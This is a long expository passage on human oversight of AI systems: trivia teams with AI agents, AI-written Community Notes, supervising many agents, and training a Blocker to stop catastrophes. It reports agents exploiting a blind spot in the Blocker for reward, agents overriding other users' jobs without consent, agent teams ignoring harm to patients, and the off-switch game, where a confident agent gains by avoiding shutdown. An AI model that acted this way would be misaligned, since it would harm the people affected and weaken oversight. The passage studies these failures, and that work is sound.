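The doctors never saw the models' answers, but the trivia players in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) did. The study covered two tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Each team of players chose two agents as teammates. On some questions, the players first agreed on an answer among themselves. They then saw each agent's answer, confidence score and explanation, discussed them and gave a final answer.

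| Answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players before seeing the agents' answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better agent on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Players after seeing the agents' answers | 81.7% |

On 81.2% of questions, either the players or an agent had the right answer at the start. The final score was slightly higher, so the discussions must sometimes have produced a right answer that nobody started with.

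Agreement on a wrong answer could mislead the players badly. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in only 3.9% of the cases where one could have helped, but in 64.5% of the cases where one agent repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Strong teams were especially prone to this. Players gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but did so more than 10% of the time when both agents agreed on the wrong answer. Such agreement is weak evidence because the same misleading clue may have fooled everyone who gave that answer.

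A majority vote among the players and their two agents would have done even worse. It would have been wrong every time, because in both situations two of the three gave the same wrong answer. After discussion, the players still found the right answer about a third of the time in the first situation and kept it most of the time in the second.

Explanations may have helped players, who abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Confidence scores were much less useful, and players who relied on them to revise an answer were right only 52.3% of the time. When agents disagreed, players got better at choosing between them over the tournament, going from 27.1% correct to 75.0%.

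The question writers had looked for weaknesses in both people and AI, so the teams had more to gain from combining answers than they might on ordinary questions. The agents' explanations and confidence also varied together, so the tournament can't show how much each influenced the players.

### How Community Notes weighs opposing views

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), pools judgments on a much larger scale. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. Software uses the ratings to select which notes everyone on X can see.

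*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that AI systems and people both write notes but only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025 and continued to let only people rate notes.

A simple vote would let whichever political side had more raters decide. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original solution, which predicts each rating from four terms:

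predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is.
- iₙ is the note's own helpfulness, which decides whether X shows it.
- fᵤ × fₙ is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's.

The software infers raters' viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, because it has no direct data on what they believe. It picks the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values that is five times as heavy for μ, iᵤ and iₙ as for the viewpoint terms. The model therefore attributes a rating to viewpoint where it can, and attributes only what is left to the note itself.

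Suppose raters on one side have a viewpoint of +1 and raters on the other have −1, and both would rate an average note 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives approximate scores for three notes with 100 ratings each when the raters' own terms are held fixed.

| Ratings | Share helpful | Note's score (iₙ) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 from each side, all helpful | 100% | Above 0.40 |
| 100 from one side, all helpful | 100% | 0.08 |
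| 90 helpful from one side, 10 unhelpful from the other | 90% | 0.02 |

The original system showed a note publicly if it scored at least 0.40, so only the first note would appear. Its support can't come from a shared viewpoint, because a viewpoint that pleased one side would put off the other. The model attributes most of the second note's support to viewpoint, because a shared viewpoint could explain it.

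An earlier version of Community Notes required 84% of a note's ratings to be helpful, which would have let all three notes through. In a survey experiment, notes chosen by that rule made people 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 41% for notes chosen by the new type of model. But Wojcik and colleagues used this survey to select their algorithm, and selecting an algorithm this way tends to overstate its effect. In a later survey, notes chosen by the selected algorithm reduced agreement by about 26%.

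### AI-written notes and the people who rate them

Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the Community Notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

People seem to like these notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all rated the AI's notes higher on average. The advantage was about ten percentage points in the centre and smaller towards the extremes, especially on the right.

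Despite this, only 13% of the AI's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of the human ones. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and got fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes). The scoring model pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher.

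R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and gives a more favourable comparison:

| | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached helpful status | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated unhelpful overall | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Still needed more ratings | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Ratings used per helpful note | 304 | 908 |
| Unhelpful ratings that said "note not needed" | 50.6% | 42.4% |

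AI-written notes therefore used raters' time more efficiently, although part of the gap may reflect which posts AI writers chose and when their notes appeared. But raters also marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, which the R Street Institute estimates took about 6,900 hours. Some of these notes were accurate but were written about jokes as if they were serious. Most notes, whether written by AI or people, never got a verdict because too few people rated them or because their support came from one side.

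X limits this load by capping how many notes each AI writer can submit a day. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the cap depends on the writer's hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, as a share of its notes. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500.

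X's own AI writer predicts which posts will get a helpful note, drops drafts that raters seem likely to dislike, and deletes submitted notes if the first few ratings are bad, sometimes after only three. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of helpful notes, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. People still decide which notes appear, but they increasingly choose from notes that software has already filtered.

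The AI writer also learned from notes that people had found helpful, so it may write to please raters as well as to be accurate. An outside study that Miller and colleagues cite found that 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it was published before AI writers joined. If most notes now come from a few similar models, those models may also miss the same kinds of misleading post, and raters can't correct this because they only judge notes that have been written.

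That makes human writers valuable even if their average note does worse. Of the posts with a helpful note in June, 30% had no AI-written note, while 42% had no human-written one. Miller and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. It could also mean people are giving up on writing notes, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) warns that AI writers may affect participation. Human output stayed fairly stable through March 2026, so there was little early sign of people giving up.

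### Voting compared with discussion

Voting keeps judgments independent, but voters can't share what they know. In a discussion, one person can explain what the others missed, but a mistake stated confidently can also spread.

*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, by Natali, Marconi and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 46 students solved 19 logic puzzles. Everyone first answered alone and stated their confidence. Some then worked individually with a simulated AI that was right on 13 of the puzzles, while others worked in groups of four. The groups either discussed the puzzle before seeing the AI's answer or saw the answer first.

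| Stage | Discussion first | AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Vote weighted by confidence | 50% | 58% |
| After discussion, before AI advice | 58% | Not measured |
| Final answer | 75% | 79% |

Individuals with the AI scored 69%, about the same as the AI alone, which scored 68%. Discussion seems to have helped in a way that a vote on the same four answers did not. Groups that talked first followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often.

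The experiment is too small to show which order is better. The paper mentions six groups, but its statistics imply seven. Neither kind of group did significantly better than the AI. Groups that saw the AI's answer first also had two minutes to discuss it, while the others had only one minute. Natali and colleagues suggest that groups that had already agreed on an answer may have been reluctant to reopen the question. As with individuals, having groups answer first at least lets us see the AI's influence.

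Another option is to assign an AI to argue against whatever the group prefers. This could help in cases like the trivia tournament, where players kept wrong answers because an agent agreed with them. An assigned critic objects whether or not the group is right, so its objection carries less information than a spontaneous one, and the group has to judge the argument itself.

Evidence for this is mostly indirect. The debate experiments gave some support for hearing both sides, but their judges worked alone. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory study in which argumentative feedback from an AI was especially effective at improving human-written notes.

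De and colleagues studied the reverse arrangement, in which people criticise an AI's draft. Since February 2026, X has offered "collaborative notes", which an AI writes and then revises in response to people's ratings and suggestions. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim improved it most. The AI often adopted factual corrections but rarely accepted judgments about policy, such as whether a post needed a note. The drafts improved but reached helpful status less often than ordinary notes, largely because too few people rated them. Discussion also takes more of people's already scarce time than voting does.

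### Who can change or stop the group's decision

Whoever sets the weights can decide disputes in advance. With the invented weights in the diagnosis example, two models that agreed on a first choice would outscore two doctors who agreed on another, by 2.4 to 2. An operator could also outvote the doctors by adding copies of a model, without changing any weights. People who rely on the result should therefore be able to see who is in the pool and how much each member counts, and extra copies of a model should not get extra votes.

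Weighting raters by past performance can also penalize dissent. The original Community Notes system ignored raters whose ratings matched the eventual verdict less than 66% of the time. This rule and other filters together removed about half of all raters. Raters who know about the rule have a reason to guess what others will say instead of giving their own judgment.

Goyal and colleagues propose a gentler version, which gives more weight to raters whose ratings track a note's estimated quality after the software has removed the effect of viewpoint. On notes with many ratings, it matched the current method's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings, and simulated attacks moved its scores less. But it estimates quality from the ratings, so the first person to recognise a new kind of error could look like a bad rater.

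A group can instead treat disagreement as a reason to review the case. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking a second doctor only when the first is unsure or disagrees with the pooled models. The first doctor's disagreement then leads to a second opinion, even if the models would have outvoted the doctor.

Whether a minority can stop a decision depends on how many objections the rule requires. Suppose three independent reviewers check an AI agent's actions, each with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate.

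| Rule | Harmful actions stopped | Acceptable actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can stop an action | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| Two must object | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three must object | 51.2% | 0.01% |

A majority vote makes the fewest mistakes if harmful and acceptable actions are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad. If a harmful action could be disastrous, it may be better to let any one reviewer stop it, despite the extra false alarms. Correlated errors among reviewers weaken this protection, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts.

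Community Notes gives minorities a different kind of veto. A note objecting to a post stays hidden unless people with opposing views support it, so an organised group can suppress it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that lost its helpful status after a Telegram channel urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate it as unhelpful, though the timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that the algorithm suppressed many helpful notes. New accounts are a particular weakness, because the model treats raters as neutral until it has estimated their viewpoint.

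If a company required opposing groups to agree before it issued a warning about its AI system, the system's supporters could block the warning. Requiring the groups to agree before the system could act would instead let either group stop the action.

A dissenter in a discussion can try to persuade the others but cannot stop them unless the group's rules allow it. The trivia players could stop their AI teammates by muting them on questions where an agent could answer without asking the players. They still saw a muted agent's suggestions on the questions they discussed. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active, although 73% of the muting decisions came later than was ideal.

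## One person supervising many agents

Each trivia team had only two AI teammates to keep track of. When someone supervising ten agents is busy with one, the others either wait or carry on unsupervised.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Roboticists studied this problem long before people had AI agents to supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once the "fan-out". It depends on how long a robot keeps working acceptably when nobody is paying attention, and on how much attention it then needs:

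fan-out = (unattended running time + attention time) ÷ attention time

Suppose an AI agent runs for 18 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of review. One person can supervise at most (18 + 2) ÷ 2 = 10 agents, because the other nine can work while the person reviews one. If each review takes 6 minutes, the limit falls to (18 + 6) ÷ 6 = 4.

Attention time includes choosing which robot to help, working out what is happening to it, planning what it should do and telling it. The first two steps take longer as the number of robots grows, so adding robots lowers the limit on how many one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that catching up on each robot's situation matters most. Someone supervising AI agents has the same difficulty when returning to one after dealing with nine others.

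Unattended running time also depends on the person supervising. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first estimated this time by measuring how long simulated robots could run by themselves. The estimates were too high because people redirected robots that were heading for dead ends and gave shorter errands to robots they didn't trust.

### Waiting and simultaneous requests

One person can keep ten agents running in the first example only if the agents need attention strictly in turn. In practice, some will need it at the same time. If running and review times vary randomly around averages of 18 and 2 minutes, a standard queueing model gives an average wait for review of about four minutes with ten agents and two minutes with seven.

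Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = unattended running time ÷ (attention time + waiting time) + 1

A four-minute wait therefore lowers the limit from ten agents to four, since 18 ÷ (2 + 4) + 1 = 4. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. In a simulation with unmanned aircraft, accounting for both kinds of waiting cut the predicted number of aircraft one operator could supervise by up to 67%, and unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting. Even when the aircraft were automated enough that operators only handled exceptions, unnoticed problems cut the number by 36%.

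Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. An agent that needs 2 minutes of attention in every 20 takes up 10% of a person's time, so one person could supervise seven such agents without exceeding 70%.

Robots can wait a long time for an operator's help even when the operator's average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from tests with one robot at a time, that supervising ten would take between 8.5% and 30.8% of an operator's time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages don't set an upper bound on the number of simultaneous alerts or on waiting times.

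### Why the formula doesn't measure the quality of review

The formula measures how much time a person spends on each agent, but not how well they use that time. If a reviewer spends ten seconds on each agent instead of two minutes, the limit rises from 10 agents to 109.

Olsen and Goodrich's simplest robot stopped when it met an obstacle, so the operator could see that it was stuck, and could see it moving again after a good instruction. An AI agent may keep working after it has made a mistake, and if it stops for approval, a careless approval restarts it just as well as a careful one.

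The formula therefore estimates how many agents a person can keep busy, which may be far more than the number whose mistakes the person would catch. In the Magentic-UI study, people took about four minutes to catch an error and still accepted almost half of the wrong answers. With four-minute reviews and agents that run for 18 minutes each, the formula would give a limit of five agents, but it would not account for those missed errors.

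### How long agents run in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from about 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Experienced users approved fewer actions by hand but interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in around 9%.

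Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every action and instead step in when something needs correcting, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. That is plausible, but an interruption rate doesn't measure how many problems people missed. Of the interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. People who approve actions by hand also have less need to interrupt, since they can refuse at the prompt.

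People were less involved in harder tasks. On Anthropic's public API, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. In Claude Code, Claude partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These figures cover only Anthropic's models, and Claude classified the tasks.

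They also predate auto mode becoming the default. In auto mode, a classifier replaces most approval prompts. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product blog, Vorwerck (2026) writes that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The article doesn't give the actual times or an exact definition of an interruption.

If an agent's unattended time rose from 2 to 18 minutes and each review still took 2 minutes, one person could supervise ten agents instead of two. But each agent may also produce nine times as much work to check between reviews, and if reviews grew to 18 minutes, the limit would still be two. Most of the gain therefore depends on people checking a smaller share of the work. Checking less may be reasonable for dangerous commands, since the classifier caught far more of them than people did in Anthropic's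 experiment, but the classifier doesn't check whether the agent's work is correct.

Users in Vorwerck's article supervise their agents more closely when the work is riskier. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro runs three or four sessions at once, and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. He still checks the agent's reviews of other people's code before they are sent. An engineer at the software company Gusto approves every action by hand when an agent is working on production infrastructure.

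Many organisations gave agents much less autonomy in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people building agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with data on the number of steps, 68% ran at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Interviews with 20 teams suggested that this was deliberate, as 16 of them used workflows with predefined steps, mainly to keep the agents reliable.

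The survey ran from July to October 2025 and recruited many participants through the researchers' professional networks and events for agent developers. Pan and colleagues warn against treating its percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. A step can take a second or an hour, so a ten-step limit doesn't determine how many agents one person can supervise.

### When no agent takes responsibility

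The supervision formula assumes that each machine works independently. But when agents work on a shared project, it may go wrong even if each does its own part properly.

In psychology, "diffusion of responsibility" is people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for similar behaviour in AI agents. They compared one coding agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the project into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The researchers repeated the comparison with five Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

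In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The software could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. At $4,000 per treatment, the average cost would be at least $1,080 per patient. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

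The team built on Mythos Preview scored about 59 percentage points lower on safety than the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. So an organisation can't predict from one task how a team will behave on another.

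A model was used to check the transcripts of the sepsis runs for whether any agent tested the complete software, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did each of these less often. Coders who finished their own part often did not run the whole system, and those who saw a problem sometimes treated it as someone else's job.

The table shows how much better each arrangement did than the ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column shows the advantage that remains after statistically adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing.

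| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change any file. In the safety document, the manager set out the system's safety requirements for all the coders. The document seems to have made the coders' individual decisions more cautious without making them test more. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

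Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including having agents review each other's work, telling every coder to take responsibility for safety, and requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. Requiring coders to report problems achieves little if nobody looks for them.

The adjusted figures suggest but cannot prove that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap on the sepsis task. The evidence was weaker on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. They also took the single agent's choices as the standard, although the two goals conflicted and a more cautious system necessarily cost more. The lead was an AI agent, so the experiment doesn't show that naming a human safety lead would work as well.

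### When each agent serves a different person

Agents can also interfere with each other because they work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) created 77 scenarios in which several users had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared a single coordinator agent that served everyone with a team of agents that each served one user and could send messages.

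The table gives results for two models. The first two rows show the value the group achieved as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row shows how often the agents booked an urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient they displaced.

| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 separate agents | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
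| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for releasing software | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The failures differed between settings. In the computing-budget setting, many agents in larger groups did nothing. As groups grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a manager who looked only at the group's results might see no reason to object.

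In the clinic, agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. When details about urgent patients arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all the facts in 80% of the cases Opus 5 missed. In the personal-assistant setting, a user's request almost always went to the agent that placed the final order, but in roughly a third to a half of runs that agent placed the order before reading the request.

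The remedies also varied by setting. Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget. Clearer instructions raised the clinic score for Opus 5's separate agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's score. In the personal-assistant setting, letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts in that setting, Opus 5 agents met the request in 45.5% of reruns with no change and in 73.1% when software made them read their messages before ordering.

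### What each arrangement lets through

One person can't follow every exchange in a group like this, so an organisation has to decide what that person will see.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | What it tends to let through |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent that reports upward | One report on all the agents | Problems that the coordinator misses or leaves out |
| Sampling | A few agents or results at a time | Brief problems, and harm done between checks |
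| Alerts by exception | Events that match a rule | Unforeseen problems, and real alerts lost among false ones |
| Several supervisors with divided duties | Each person's own share | Problems that fall between two people's duties |

A coordinating agent saves the supervisor the most attention and can notice conflicts between agents. But the ordinary teams in *Aligning AI Teams* already had a manager, and they did worse than a single agent.

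In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A coordinator's report may also give no sign of a breakdown. In 26 of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had written. Because all these runs failed, they don't show how often coordinators prevent failures. A person who relies on a coordinator should still be able to inspect the agents' work directly.

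Sampling gives the person that direct view. Olsen and Goodrich compare it to a security guard whose screen shows each camera in turn, so a fast intruder may slip past. If a person watches ten agents in turn for two minutes each, they have a 35% chance of seeing a problem visible for only five minutes. Lasting damage is easier to find, but the person may not look at the affected agent for up to 18 minutes. Early checks may be especially useful, since half of the errors that Wang and colleagues traced arose in the first 18% of the run.

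Alerts direct a supervisor's attention to where it is needed only if the rule that triggers them is a good one. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a system that shows the guard whichever camera detects the most movement will keep showing trees on a windy day. Agents can also decide when to ask for help. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes robots that choose whether to interrupt a busy operator. This can shorten the queue of requests, but an agent that doesn't recognise its mistake won't ask for help.

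An alert also has to lead to an effective response. In 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a problem but no response removed the error. Two teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed combine alerts with sampling. A model sends low-confidence results to experts, who also check a random selection of the rest.

Adding a second supervisor gives each person more time but may not double what they achieve together. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, had 48 people search simulated buildings for bombs, some alone and some in pairs. In a harder version that also involved clearing mines, pairs found only about 30 mines on average, compared with 28 for people working alone, partly because the remaining mines were harder to find. But people in pairs reported less mental effort and answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander, so they had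 more attention to spare.

Pairs in which one person controlled most of the mine-clearing robots tended to find more mines, which suggests that dividing duties can help. But the experiment included only 16 pairs across both versions, and the researchers didn't assign these roles.

Dividing agents among supervisors can also hide problems between agents. Suppose four people supervise five agents each. In 150 of the 190 possible pairs of agents, the two agents have different supervisors. If they interfere with each other, each supervisor may see only their own agent's part in the problem. The supervisors could instead divide the work by type of risk, with one person watching what all the agents send outside the company and another testing the combined result. Someone would still need responsibility for the whole system and the authority to stop any agent in it.

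## What machines and people learn from working together

When a supervisor stops or redirects an agent, the correction deals with one problem. A record of the correction can also serve as training data for the agent, or for a second model that monitors it, to help prevent similar problems later. Supervisors also learn where an agent tends to fail, but they may get less practice at the work they have to check.

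### Turning corrections into training data

One way to teach a machine a task is to record an expert doing it and train the machine to copy the recording. This often fails on tasks with many steps, because a recording of an expert doing the task well has no examples of how to recover from mistakes. Suppose a machine that steers a car makes a mistake on 1% of steps. If it recovers from each mistake at once, it will spend an average of one step off course on a 100-step drive. But if its first mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went, and it stays lost, the average rises to about 37 steps.

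Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced an algorithm called DAgger that collects an expert's advice on the situations the learner gets into:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first version of the learner.
2. The learner does the task, with the expert controlling some of the steps.
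3. For every situation that came up, the expert gives the action they would have taken.
4. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the learner on everything and return to step 2.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the mixture in step 2 as β × expert + (1 − β) × learner, where β is the chance that the expert controls a given step. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game, where the expert was a human, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program.

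Step 3 is easy for a program but awkward for a person, who has to say how they would steer while the learner is driving. The learner may also crash. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the person instead watches and decides when to take over. This is more natural for the person, but the learner gets a correction only if the person notices a problem.

People can also teach a task they can't do themselves, as long as they can recognise a better attempt. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. A model learned to give each clip a score, r, that predicted their answers:

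chance that the person prefers clip A = exp(r of A) ÷ (exp(r of A) + exp(r of B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. A simulated robot then practised to raise its score, and it could do backflips after about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. AI companies later used the same method to train chatbots.

### Teaching a second model to block

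A machine that learns by trial and error usually has to try a harmful action before it can learn to avoid it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether a person could prevent every such error while AI agents learned to play three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would have caused a catastrophe. The software replaced each blocked action with a safe one and penalized the agent. A second model, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking for the rest of the training.

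The researchers chose which outcomes counted as catastrophes, such as the agent shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. They included only outcomes the agent could still avoid at the last moment, so the person overseeing it didn't need to be good at the games.

The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the player has to escape from a coyote, it cut deaths on the first level from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier version had done much worse. Agents could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by moving on to the second. The early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent began waiting for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker apparently didn't detect the danger. The agent had found this gap through random exploration and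 kept using it because doing so earned more reward.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. The retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20. In a system like this, every frame in which the person fails to intervene becomes an example of safe behaviour, so a lapse of attention can lead to errors long after the person has stopped supervising.

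Agents that were penalized for catastrophes, but could still cause them, never stopped completely. In Pong, this was seemingly because the agent's network partly forgot what it had learned about avoiding catastrophes after a long time without one. The Blocker therefore had to stay on permanently.

The main limit was human labour, which Saunders and colleagues estimated with a formula:

watching time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

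In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. But once an agent had learned to avoid the danger, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days. Someone therefore has to watch a better-behaved agent for longer to train its overseer. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents take much longer to reach all the dangerous places, the estimate was at least a year.

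Saunders and colleagues suggested having agents seek out catastrophes early and calling the person only when an agent encountered an unfamiliar situation. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a related system, in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy learned from human demonstrations. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the ThriftyDAgger method uses novelty and risk to decide when intervention is needed.

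Robots have also become better at learning from each correction. A method called RLIF treats each time a person steps in as a penalty, which is useful when someone can see that a robot is going wrong but doesn't know the best way to fix it. Another system, HIL-SERL, learns from people's demonstrations and corrections as well as the robot's own attempts. Its developers, Luo, Xu and colleagues, reported in 2024 that real robots using it learned precise manipulation tasks almost perfectly in one to two and a half hours.

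In most of these systems, a person still has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives all three jobs to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot and also decides when to hand back control. A person can still take over from both. This saves labour, but it leaves that person with the kind of monitoring job Bainbridge warned about, with even fewer chances to practise.

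In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model does much the same job as the Blocker. A language model can recognise a dangerous command without first being trained on 120 examples of a person blocking similar ones, so the human labour required is less of an obstacle than it was in 2017. But the second model still misses some actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

### Why uncertainty can make a machine accept correction

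A blocker constrains an agent even if the agent has no reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed a way to give agents such a reason in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's goals from their behaviour. In the ordinary version, a robot that watches a person fetch coffee might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. In the cooperative version, the robot and the person share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updates these probabilities as the person acts. The person therefore has a reason to teach the robot, even if that means doing the task less efficiently for a while.

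*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, applies this idea to shutdown. Suppose an agent is considering whether to reorganise a company's database. It estimates a 60% chance that this would help, which is worth +10, and a 40% chance that it would do harm, which is worth −10. It has three options:

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
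- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits for a person who always knows what would help, the person allows a good action and switches the agent off before a bad one. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The agent does best by waiting, because the person has information it lacks. If it were certain that the action would help, acting and waiting would both be worth 10, so it would gain nothing by leaving the person able to switch it off. Even a small penalty for delay would then make it act without waiting.

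Human error also gives the agent less reason to wait. Let q be the agent's confidence that the action is good, and let p be the chance that the person judges correctly, whether the action is good or bad. With these payoffs, acting is worth 10 × (2q − 1) and waiting is worth 10 × (p + q − 1). An agent that is at least 50% confident should therefore wait only if p is greater than q.

| Agent's confidence | Person's accuracy | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
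|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 80% | 2 | 4 |
| 60% | 55% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 80% | 8 | 7 |
| 100% | 100% | 10 | 10 |

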